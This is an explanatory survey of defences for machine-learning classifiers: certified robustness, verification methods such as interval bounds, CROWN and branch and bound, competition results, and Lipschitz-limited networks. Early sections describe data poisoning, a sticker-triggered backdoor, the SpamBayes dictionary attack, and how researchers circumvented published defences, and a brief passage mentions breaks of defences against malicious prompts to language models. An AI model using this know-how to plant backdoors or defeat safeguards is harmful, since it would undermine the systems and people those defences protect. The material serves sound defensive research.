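# Certified robustness, uncertainty estimates and data sanitisation as defences for machine learning: what they guarantee and what they do not

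## Attacks at training time and at prediction time, and what counts as a guarantee

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. An image classifier receives a photograph as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour at each pixel, and computes a score for every class. It predicts the class with the highest score. The scores depend on internal numbers called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the scores fit a large set of labelled examples. Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people deliberately interfere with a classifier's training or predictions, and how to stop them. An outsider can tamper with the inputs that a finished classifier receives or with the examples from which it learns.

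Attacks at prediction time, which alter a model's inputs, are better known than attacks at training time. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong, and the alteration is often too small for a person to notice. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, mentions altered images that caused classifiers to mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs. The attacker does not change the classifier in such attacks.

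The spam filter SpamBayes can be attacked through its training data. It learns from past mail how strongly each word points to spam. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made it useless with access to only 1% of the training messages. As Mason (2008) summarised the attack in *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, the attacker loads spam with huge dictionaries. The filter correctly learns that these messages are spam, but it also learns to treat every ordinary word in them as slight evidence of spam, so genuine mail, which consists of ordinary words, also looks like spam. Nelson and colleagues also built a focused version that keeps specific emails from reaching the victim.

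Both are cases of *data poisoning*, which means adding or altering training examples to change what a model learns. The dictionary attack is untargeted ("availability poisoning" in the NIST taxonomy) because it ruins the filter for mail in general. Blocking one particular email is targeted poisoning. A *backdoor* is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present in the input. Suppose an attacker adds photographs of stop signs with a small yellow sticker to a training set and labels them as speed-limit signs. The resulting model may read ordinary stop signs perfectly, pass every routine test, and fail whenever the sticker is present. An attacker using a backdoor therefore acts first on the training data and later on the input.

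### Threat models and the size of a change

A claim that a model is robust means little without a *threat model*, which specifies what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. For poisoning, the limit is usually a number or share of training examples. A "white-box" attacker has the model's architecture and weights and knows the defence, while a "black-box" attacker can typically only send inputs and see the outputs. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, argue that a believable threat model grants the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and the ability to send queries. They also reject artificial limits on computing power, so they consider two models equally robust if an attack succeeds equally often on both but takes ten seconds on one and one second on the other.

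For adversarial examples the limit is usually a distance. Scale every value of the image to lie between 0 and 1, and write the change as a list δ with one entry per value. Two measures of its size dominate the literature:

- the l-infinity distance, max |δᵢ|, is the largest change to any single value;
- the l2 distance, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … ), is ordinary straight-line length in a space with as many dimensions as the image has values.

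All inputs within a stated distance, the radius, of a given input form a *norm ball*.

When every value in an image changes by the same amount, the l2 length of the change grows with the number of values, while its l-infinity size stays the same. Image files commonly store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the smallest possible step is 1/255, about 0.004. Changing every value by one step, which no viewer would notice, has an l-infinity size of 1/255 and an l2 length of √d/255, where d is the number of values. CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 × 32 pixels with three colours each, or 3,072 values, so the l2 length is 55.4/255 = 0.22. An ImageNet photograph, at the usual 224 × 224 pixels, has 150,528 values, so the same change has an l2 length of 388/255 = 1.52.

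Researchers commonly test CIFAR-10 models at an l2 radius of 0.5, which lets an attacker change every value by about 2.3 steps out of 255, or a single value by half its range. On an ImageNet photograph, the same radius spread evenly allows a change of a third of a step per value. The usual l-infinity radii are 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. An l2 ball would need a radius of 1.74 to contain every change allowed at 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

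### Why defences that passed their tests kept failing

Most attacks on images use the gradient, which gives, for each input value, the direction in which a small change would most increase the model's error. The standard version, projected gradient descent, starts from a random point in the norm ball around the image. It then repeats one update, here for the l-infinity distance:

xₙₑₓₜ = Proj( x + α · sign(∇L(x, y)) )

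L is a loss that grows as the model's prediction moves away from the true label y, α is the step size, and Proj moves the result back into the ball if the step has left it. If the model is undefended, the search usually finds an adversarial example within a few hundred steps.

A defence can make this search fail by removing the adversarial examples, or by spoiling the gradient so that the search cannot find examples that are still there. The standard attack gives the same good result in both cases. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 whose designers claimed, without proof, that they would hold against a white-box attacker. They found that seven relied on spoiled gradients, which they call "obfuscated". Their new attacks, kept within each defence's own threat model, circumvented six of these defences completely and the seventh partly.

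Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that on a ten-level scale 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. The output changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues ran the model unchanged in the forward direction and substituted a smooth function for the encoding only when they computed the gradient. The substitute's gradient is slightly wrong, but close enough that many small steps still lead to an adversarial example. For defences that resize or pad the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws, because the gradient from a single draw misleads the search.

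| Defence | Accuracy under attack, as its designers reported it | Accuracy under the attack by Athalye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (CIFAR-10) | 50% | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Cropping, compressing or rebuilding the image (ImageNet) | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves the image towards more typical ones (CIFAR-10) | 46% | 9% |

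Athalye and colleagues also listed five symptoms of a spoiled gradient, each of them something that should not happen if the attack is working properly:

- a single large step beats many small ones;
- an attacker without access to the model does better than one with access;
- an attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images;
- random guessing finds adversarial examples where the gradient search does not;
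- a larger radius brings no more success.

They warned that the list might miss cases, but researchers began to use it as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can obfuscate its gradients without showing any of the five signs on the list.

The better test is an *adaptive attack*, which is designed with knowledge of a specific defence, after that defence is final, and is limited only by the threat model. According to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the share of new defences whose designers tried an adaptive attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But when they attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had already been tested adaptively,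 they substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. A common mistake in the earlier tests was to reuse an attack that had broken another defence without changing it to suit the new one. The successful attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than those the designers had tried. However, no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

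That conclusion now looks too strong. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) gave language-model agents the papers and code of published defences. Using mid-2025 models, their best ensemble of agents broke 37% of the defences, and 87% of those rewritten as clean teaching exercises. An earlier version of the same work, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), reports that later analysis has shown over thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. For language models, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) likewise reports full or substantial breaks of twelve well-known defences against malicious prompts.

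No number of failed attacks can prove that a defence is secure, because an attacker needs only one method that works and the defender has to rule out every method.

### Adversarial training, the uncertified standard of comparison

One of the nine defences of 2018 came through with its claims intact and its accuracy still respectable. *Adversarial training* attacks the model throughout training and teaches it the right answer on the altered inputs. Formally, it looks for weights θ that minimise the average over the training data of

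max L(x + δ, y; θ), taken over all δ in the norm ball.

Athalye and colleagues could not reduce an adversarially trained model's accuracy below 47% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, and found no sign that its robustness came from making gradients less useful to the attacker. The claims for cascade adversarial training, a closely related method, also held up, but they were much weaker (about 15% accuracy at roughly half the radius). Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training lowered accuracy to 30%, because its designers had trained the combined model against a weak attack and it had learned to resist only that one.

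Robustness has improved since then. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, draws on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model there keeps 75.28% accuracy at 8/255. Its clean accuracy, the share of unattacked test images it gets right, is 93.6%, against 99.5% for the best ordinary model. Much of such a gap can come from differences in architecture, so Bunzel also compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same design. The robust models' clean accuracy was then lower by an average of 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the threat model. The protection from adversarial training also does not carry over from one threat model to another, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes in its review of defences.

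It also comes with no proof. The maximum in the formula is too hard to compute exactly, so the training procedure substitutes the most damaging change that its own attack can find. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that training therefore minimises a lower bound on the true worst case, and that only tests with known attacks can measure the resulting robustness. The 75.28% is the accuracy that remained under four particular attacks, and a better attack could lower it.

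### Four kinds of claim

Statements about these defences come in four kinds, which differ in what it would take to prove them wrong.

The strongest guarantee is a proof that covers every change the threat model allows. Brau and colleagues call a classifier f ε-robust at an input x if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x. Take a toy classifier that answers "yes" when 3x₁ − 2x₂ is above zero. At the input (0.5, 0.4) the score is 0.7. If an attacker may move each value by at most 0.1, the score can fall by at most 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, so it stays above zero. This proves that none of the infinitely many allowed changes alters the answer, without testing any of them. If the attacker may move each value by 0.15, the score can fall by 0.75, which is enough to change the answer. Such a proof for one prediction is called a *certificate*. Unless the proof or the software contains an error,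 an attacker can change a certified prediction only by going outside the threat model. A confidently wrong prediction can also have a certificate, because the proof establishes only that the prediction is stable. Researchers therefore report *certified accuracy*, the share of test inputs that a model both classifies correctly and certifies at a stated radius.

Some certificates hold only with a stated probability. The certifier estimates a quantity from random samples, and an unlucky sample can lead it to certify a prediction that an allowed change would alter. The chance of this error depends on the certifier's random draws, not on the attacker's actions. Taking more samples reduces it but requires more computation. With a failure probability of 0.1% per input, a run over 10,000 images may produce up to ten false certificates on average.

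A guarantee that holds on average over a population is weaker in a different way. Suppose a method guarantees that its sets of candidate labels contain the true label for 90% of inputs. If 80% of the inputs are easy and the method succeeds on 95% of them, it can fail on 30% of the rest and still meet the guarantee. The guarantee also assumes that new inputs come from the same source as those used to set the method up, and an attacker who chooses the inputs breaks that assumption.

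A measured success rate covers only the tests that were run. For robustness, accuracy under known attacks is an upper bound on accuracy under the best possible attack, up to the sampling error of a finite test set. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, so when both figures exist for the same model and threat model, the true value lies between them.

The three families of defence against these attacks rest on different kinds of claim. Certificates defend against adversarial examples with proofs of the first or second kind, and some also cover a limited number of poisoned training examples. Uncertainty estimates flag inputs unlike the training data, whether an attacker or chance produced them. The best carry a guarantee on average and most have only measured rates, which is little protection against an attacker who can see the score and work against it. Carlini and Wagner had evaded ten proposed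 detectors of adversarial examples by 2017. Data sanitisation defends against poisoning and backdoors by removing or repairing suspicious training examples, and it too is mostly supported by measured rates. A certificate cannot replace sanitisation, because it applies to the trained model, including any backdoor. If the model has one, the proof may hold for the answer that the attacker planted.

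## Certificates from bounds computed through the network

A linear classifier is easy to certify because the worst change to each input value is obvious and the effects add up. A neural network applies a non-linear step after each linear one, which makes the worst change much harder to find. The most common non-linear step is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. Each neuron in a ReLU network computes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant, and applies the ReLU to the result.

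*Verification* means proving that a network's output has a stated property for every input in a stated region, or finding an input for which the property fails. For a classifier with scores f and true label y, the robustness property is

f_y(x′) − f_i(x′) > 0 for every x′ in the norm ball and every other class i.

An input that breaks this property, called a counterexample, is an adversarial example. A *verifier* is a program that attempts verification, and it needs the network's weights. It is *sound* if it never certifies a prediction that an allowed change could alter. Given enough time, a *complete* verifier also finds either a proof or a counterexample in every case. An *incomplete* verifier may return "unknown", which leaves open whether the prediction is safe, but if it is sound, any prediction it certifies is still proven safe.

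### Why exact verification is hard

If we knew whether each ReLU's input was positive or negative, the network would reduce to a linear function, and standard methods would find the worst case quickly. But n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of signs. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) worked on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs, which allow up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

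Most of these combinations never occur and a clever method might avoid them, but it is very unlikely that any method is fast on every network, because Katz and colleagues also showed that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The idea is to rewrite 3-SAT, a well-known logic problem, as a verification problem. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "a or b or not c". If true is 1 and false is 0, this clause fails only when a and b are 0 and c is 1. A neuron computing ReLU(c − a − b) equals 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. With one such neuron per clause, the total of their outputs is zero only if every clause holds. A network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, but for an input x, the expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. Requiring the total of these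 expressions over all inputs to be zero therefore rules out the values in between.

Some input brings both totals to zero exactly when the logic problem has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, and nobody knows an algorithm that does. Such networks also make good tests for verifiers, because their designer can know the right answers in advance. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest that includes 100 of them.

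NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and practical networks are often easier to verify. Katz and colleagues found that their search could ignore many ReLUs. They proved, for example, that the ACAS Xu networks always advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Some of the original ACAS Xu queries took days or never finished. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers settled all 186 of them with a limit of 116 seconds per query.

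### Interval bound propagation

The simplest incomplete method is *interval bound propagation* (IBP), which computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, one layer at a time. If the values entering a layer lie within r of a centre c, the weighted sums Wx + b lie within |W|r of Wc + b, where |W| is the weight matrix with each entry replaced by its absolute value. The ReLU then replaces any negative limit with zero. The method takes very little compute, since each layer needs only two matrix products, compared with one for an ordinary prediction.

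Take a network with two inputs, two neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), y = h₂ − h₁.

It predicts class A if y exceeds 0.5. At the input (0.6, 0.4), h₁ is 0.2, h₂ is 1.0 and y is 0.8, so the prediction is A. Now let an attacker move each input value by up to 0.1:

- x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5.
- x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and so does h₁.
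- x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and so does h₂.
- y lies between 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 and 1.2 − 0 = 1.2.

The lower limit of 0.4 is below 0.5, so IBP gives no certificate, even though the prediction is safe. Neither sum can become negative, so y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which stays between 0.6 and 1.0. y could reach 0.4 only if h₂ were 0.8, which requires x₁ = 0.5, and h₁ were 0.4, which requires x₁ = 0.7. The intervals do not record that both neurons depend on the same x₁. Such errors build up from layer to layer, and in a deep network trained in the ordinary way the intervals usually become too wide to prove anything.

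### Linear bounds: CROWN

CROWN (Zhang et al., 2018) tracks this dependence. It bounds each neuron by linear functions of the layer before it, then works backwards from the output, substituting one layer at a time, until the bound depends only on the inputs. If a neuron's sum cannot change sign within the region, its linear function is exact. This holds for both neurons in the example at a radius of 0.1, so CROWN gives y = 2x₂ and a lower limit of 0.6, which is a certificate.

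Approximation enters when a neuron's sum z can have either sign. Suppose z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Over that stretch the ReLU has a kink at zero, and CROWN encloses it between two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

If the attacker in the example can move each value by 0.14, x₁ − x₂ ranges from −0.08 to 0.48. The upper line for h₁ is then (6/7)(x₁ − x₂ + 0.08). The output subtracts h₁, so a lower limit on y needs the upper limit on h₁:

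y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (6/7)(x₁ − x₂ + 0.08) = (x₁ + 13x₂ − 0.48)/7.

The right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = 0.46 and x₂ = 0.26, where it equals 0.48, just below the 0.5 needed for a certificate. The true minimum is 0.52, and intervals give only 0.24. The choice of α affects the result when a calculation uses the lower line. A refinement called alpha-CROWN adjusts every α by gradient ascent to raise the final bound.

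### Branch and bound

The missing 0.02 comes from a single neuron whose sign is uncertain, so it helps to consider the two signs separately. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and y = 2x₂, which is at least 0.52. If x₁ ≤ x₂, then h₁ = 0 and y = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.72. Every allowed input falls into one of these cases, and y exceeds 0.5 in both, so the prediction is certified. In this example, intervals certify any radius below 0.075 and CROWN any radius below 0.133, while splitting on this one neuron certifies any radius below the true limit of 0.15.

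*Branch and bound* repeats this step. The verifier computes a bound and, if it is too weak, picks a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative and splits the problem into one part for each sign. It discards each part whose bound suffices and splits the others again. Once it has fixed the sign of every ReLU's input, the remaining problems are linear and it can solve them exactly, which makes the method complete. But the number of parts can double with every round of splits, and on hard cases the verifier runs out of time.

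The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN combines CROWN bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. The "beta" refers to a way of using the condition that defines each part. In the case x₁ ≤ x₂, the difference x₁ − x₂ is never positive, so adding a positive multiple β of it can only lower the bound:

y ≥ x₁ + x₂ + β(x₁ − x₂).

With β = 1 the right-hand side is 2x₁, which is at least 0.92, compared with a limit of 0.72 without the condition. The verifier also uses cutting planes, extra inequalities that tighten the bounds further. Li (2023) worked on this extension in *Certifiably Trustworthy Deep Learning Systems at Scale*.

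### Certified training

A network that was not trained to be verifiable is hard to verify, even with a strong verifier. Two networks can give the same answers, yet one can be easier to verify. The one-neuron network y = ReLU(2x₂) has the same output as the example network for every input change of up to 0.1, but intervals give the exact output range for the one-neuron network, 0.6 to 1.0. *Certified training* pushes the weights towards networks that are easier to verify.

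It does so by changing the loss. Let z̲ be the list of lower bounds on the margins between the true class's score and each other class's score. Then

max L(f(x′), y) ≤ L_ver = L(−z̲, y), with the maximum over all x′ in the norm ball.

Certified training minimises this upper bound on the worst-case loss, whereas adversarial training minimises a lower bound. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes the original IBP recipe, which Gowal and colleagues published in 2019. The recipe minimises κ·L + (1 − κ)·L_ver, where L is the ordinary loss and κ falls from 1 to 0 during training. It also increases the radius slowly to its final value over hundreds of passes through the data, because training is otherwise unstable.

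Kaulen and colleagues report that methods based on intervals currently give the best results, even though intervals are relatively loose and tighter bounds would bring L_ver closer to the true worst case. One likely reason is that tighter bounds are harder to optimise. A common rule in CROWN sets α to 1 if u is larger than −l and to 0 otherwise, so a tiny change in the weights can make the bound jump. Interval limits change continuously, which suits gradient descent better. CROWN-IBP, a hybrid, starts with CROWN bounds on the output and switches to plain intervals as training proceeds.

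The best recent methods train on a loss that need not be an upper bound on the worst-case loss. SABR computes interval bounds over a small box inside the norm ball, centred on an adversarial example found by projected gradient descent. MTL-IBP minimises α·L_ver + (1 − α)·L_adv, where L_adv is the loss from adversarial training and α is now a fixed weight. Training this way does not weaken the guarantee, because a complete verifier checks the finished network separately.

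The price is clean accuracy. The loss penalises a network for anything that the bounds cannot prove, including behaviour that is in fact safe, so training also suppresses useful features. The usual test network for this work has only seven layers, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes. Ladner and colleagues give figures for four such CIFAR-10 networks, trained with MTL-IBP and checked by alpha-beta-CROWN on all 10,000 test images:

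| l-infinity radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2/255 | wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8/255 | wider | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

Ladner and colleagues call these networks state of the art, but at 8/255 the best results come from networks with a built-in limit on their overall sensitivity, according to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026). For comparison, the adversarially trained model that keeps 75.28% accuracy under attack at 8/255 has 93.6% clean accuracy. Its architecture also differs, so certified training may not account for the whole gap.

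Certified accuracy counts undecided cases as failures. At 2/255, the standard network's true robust accuracy therefore lies between 66.0% and 72.6%, and the wider network's between 60.3% and 74.6%. The wider network may well be more robust, but the verifier could not prove it in the time allowed. At 8/255 the verifier settled almost every case, so a better verifier could raise certified accuracy by little more than a percentage point, and any larger gain has to come from better networks.

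Kaulen and colleagues tuned all the methods in the same way and compared them across the whole trade-off between clean and certified accuracy. The advances of recent years then looked much smaller, especially at larger radii. Earlier papers had usually compared methods at a single setting of the trade-off, which each research team had tuned itself. SABR generally did better where clean accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP where certified accuracy was high.

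### What verifiers can handle: VNN-COMP 2026

The competition gives every verifier the same networks and properties on hardware of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and "unknown" scores zero. Eleven teams entered thirteen verifiers in 2026. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams the year before.

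Alpha-beta-CROWN won again. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. But almost a third of the problems concern tiny sentence classifiers with about 4,000 weights, and it solved all of those. The results vary a good deal from one set of problems to another:

| Problem set | Weights per network | Property | Problems | Solved by alpha-beta-CROWN |
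|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | correct advice over ranges of aircraft positions and speeds | 186 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | same class after small changes | 200 | 80% |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | same class after small changes | 200 | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-10 vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | same class within 1/255 | 200 | 61.5% |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | same class after small changes | 45 | 80%, all counterexamples |
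| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | same class after changes to between one and all 150,528 values | 18 | 100% |

A network's size alone is evidently a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller than VGG-16, but their layers contain several kinds of non-linear step that are harder to enclose between straight lines. Their designers had already made them shallow and narrow to keep verification feasible, and they classify only about 60% of clean images correctly. No verifier proved any property on the traffic-sign problems. The choice of problems also affects the scores. The alpha-beta-CROWN team proposed the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer sets and left out cases that plain CROWN could prove. The VGG-16 set is very small.

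SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, runs a standard gradient attack, then CROWN and alpha-CROWN, without branching. It produced 544 proofs, about a quarter of the winner's total, which suggests how much branching contributes, although the removal of easy cases put SuperSimple at a disadvantage. But branching takes time. The CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer sets had a limit of 100 seconds per image, and Brau and colleagues conclude that complete verification is too slow for systems that must respond in real time.

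Eight of the thirteen verifiers gave at least one answer that the organisers judged wrong. Alpha-beta-CROWN had one, SuperSimple 14, nnenum 58, NeuralSAT 94 and Agate 955. These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs, but only a false proof would produce a false certificate. Agate's developer blames a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 problems solved and had no wrong answers, although its developers built it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

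The absence of a penalty is only weak evidence that a verifier is sound, because the organisers can usually expose a false proof only if someone finds a counterexample. One set of 60 problems, SoundnessBench, therefore includes counterexamples that its designers hid from standard attacks. Alpha-beta-CROWN found 45 of them, and SuperSimple's gradient attack found none. False proofs are harder to expose in the transformer set, because its designers removed nearly all cases with known counterexamples. A verifier called ACT claimed proofs for all 200 problems in that set, while alpha-beta-CROWN managed 123. ACT may handle transformers better, but it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, and nothing in the competition could confirm the extra 77 proofs. Ladner and colleagues list requiring verifiers to produce a written proof of each property they claim to have established as a longer-term goal.

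## Certificates from networks with limited sensitivity

A complete verifier may need minutes of search to certify a single image. If a network's designers know in advance how sensitive it is, they can compute a certificate from its ordinary output without search. The usual measure of sensitivity is the *Lipschitz constant*, the largest factor by which a function can multiply the distance between two inputs. If the constant is 3, two inputs at distance 0.1 have outputs at most 0.3 apart. From here on, distances are l2 unless stated otherwise.

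### From a gap between scores to a radius

Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the function that turns an image into a list of class scores. If an attacker moves the image by at most ε, the list of scores moves by at most Lε. The prediction changes only if another score catches up with the top one. The cheapest way to close a gap g is to lower the top score by g/2 and raise the runner-up by g/2, which moves the list by √((g/2)² + (g/2)²) = g/√2. An attacker who cannot move the scores that far cannot change the prediction, so the certified radius is

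(top score − second score) / (L√2).

With a gap of 0.5 and L = 1, the radius is 0.5/1.414 = 0.354. Researchers usually report results at 36/255 (0.141), 72/255 (0.282) and 108/255 (0.424), so this prediction is certified at 36/255 and 72/255 but not at 108/255. These radii are small. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 1/255 produces a perturbation with an l2 length of 0.22, which is more than 36/255.

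### Why ordinary networks get no useful certificate

Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, but an upper bound is easy to find by multiplying the constants of its layers. If one layer at most doubles distances and the next at most triples them, the two together multiply distances by at most six. The constant of a linear layer is the largest factor by which its weight matrix stretches any vector, which is the matrix's largest singular value. A ReLU never increases a distance, so its constant is 1.

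The product of these constants is usually far too large, because it is the bound for a change that lies along the most sensitive direction of every layer. Suppose one layer doubles x₁ and halves x₂, and the next halves x₁ and doubles x₂. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Ten such pairs give a product of about a million. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) reports a product on the order of 10 million for a normally trained CIFAR-10 network. With that value of L, even a score gap of 10 certifies a radius of less than a millionth.

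Ordinary networks are themselves sensitive, so a tighter bound would not solve the problem. Brau and colleagues tracked the score gap of a ResNet-56, a common type of image classifier, as they moved one CIFAR-10 image towards the decision boundary. The gap fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so no valid certificate for that image can reach even 36/255 (about 0.14).

*Orthogonal* layers remove the slack in the product. A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I, so it rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. All its singular values are 1, so the product over any number of such layers is also 1. Dividing each ordinary layer by its largest singular value would give the same product, but each pair of layers in the example would then shrink every input to a quarter of its length. After ten pairs the scores would hardly respond to the image, so the gaps would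 be tiny and the gradients too weak for training. *Orthogonium* (2026), which presents a software library of orthogonal layers, points out that they avoid this because their constant is exactly one in almost all directions.

The non-linear steps can lose signal too. A ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1 but sets negative values to zero. Many of these networks instead use MaxMin, which takes the values of two neurons and returns the larger followed by the smaller. This only reorders the values, so it preserves the length of the vector.

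### Three ways to impose the limit

The oldest of the three methods adds a penalty to the loss, such as (β/2)·‖WᵀW − I‖², which grows as W moves away from orthogonality. Training also minimises the classification loss, so the weights usually end up only close to orthogonal. If each of 50 layers has a Lipschitz constant of 1.01, the product is 1.64, which cuts every certified radius by 39%. The designers therefore have to compute the constants after training, and an estimate that is too low makes the certified radii too large.

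Parameterisation makes the limit exact. Training adjusts free parameters, and a formula turns them into an orthogonal matrix. BRONet, a network by Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, uses

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where V can be any matrix with independent columns. If V is the single column (1, 2), W has the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). It sends the vector (1, 0) to (0.6, −0.8), which also has length 1. Some earlier formulas needed iterative approximations, which could break the limit. But training has to evaluate the formula in every layer at every step. For convolutions, which apply one small grid of weights (the kernel) at every position in the image, BRONet also has to work with complex numbers in frequency space.

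The third method, manifold optimisation, keeps W within the set of orthogonal matrices. An ordinary gradient step would leave this set, much as a straight step leaves the surface of a sphere. The optimiser instead converts the gradient into a small rotation and multiplies W by it, which keeps W orthogonal. The exact rotation is a matrix exponential, I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, which takes a lot of computation. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, observed that the updates in training large models are so small that a few terms are enough. They stop after A²/2 if the size of A is below 0.05. In two dimensions, a rotation by 0.03 radians computed this way changes lengths by about one part in ten million. These errors add up, so after each pass through the data the optimiser replaces W with the nearest orthogonal matrix.

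### Losses that reward a margin

A network with L = 1 can still produce valid certificates with radii close to zero, because its score gaps may be small. A certificate at radius ε requires a gap of √2·ε, which is 0.20 for ε = 36/255 and 0.60 for ε = 108/255. The hinge loss, max(0, √2·L·ε − gap), penalises any shortfall in the gap between the true class's score and the best other score. Another common loss subtracts a fixed offset from the true class's score before the usual calculation, so that score has to exceed the others by more than the offset.

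GloRo, Leino and colleagues' method, adds an extra class that means "not certified". Its score is the runner-up's score plus √2·L·ε. Suppose the top two scores are 1.0 and 0.5 and L = 1. At ε = 36/255 the extra class scores 0.70, below the top score, so the prediction has a certificate. At ε = 108/255 it scores 1.10, above the top score, so the prediction has none. Training treats the extra class as always wrong, which pushes the network to widen the gap or reduce L. On CIFAR-10, GloRo brought the product of the layer constants down to 15.8. The network had 77.0% clean accuracy and 58.4% certified accuracy at 36/255, and checking all 10,000 test images took 0.4 seconds. Its accuracy under a standard attack was 69.2%, so the bound still failed to certify some robust predictions.

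A network only has to be insensitive near real images, so its sensitivity can be limited separately around each one. Leino and colleagues proved that if one classifier can certify a finite set of examples with such local limits, some classifier can certify the same set with a single limit for all possible inputs. Certified examples with different labels must be more than 2ε apart, so a boundary midway between them is more than ε from every example. A function that measures the distance to this boundary has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and certifies them all. The proof does not show that training can find such a function.

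Lai and colleagues argue that limiting L also limits a network's capacity, so the network cannot widen every gap at once. Their logit annealing loss includes the factor (1 − p)^β, where p is the probability of the true class after an offset. Examples with large gaps soon contribute little to the loss, so training can concentrate on the others. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, this raised the median certified radius from 0.258 to 0.284.

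### LipNeXt and earlier models

For a long time, networks with limited sensitivity gained little from greater size and did poorly on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the computation that orthogonal layers require, especially orthogonal convolutions. They proved that a convolution on a single channel (one number per image position), with the image edges wrapped round, preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the image and change the sign of its values.

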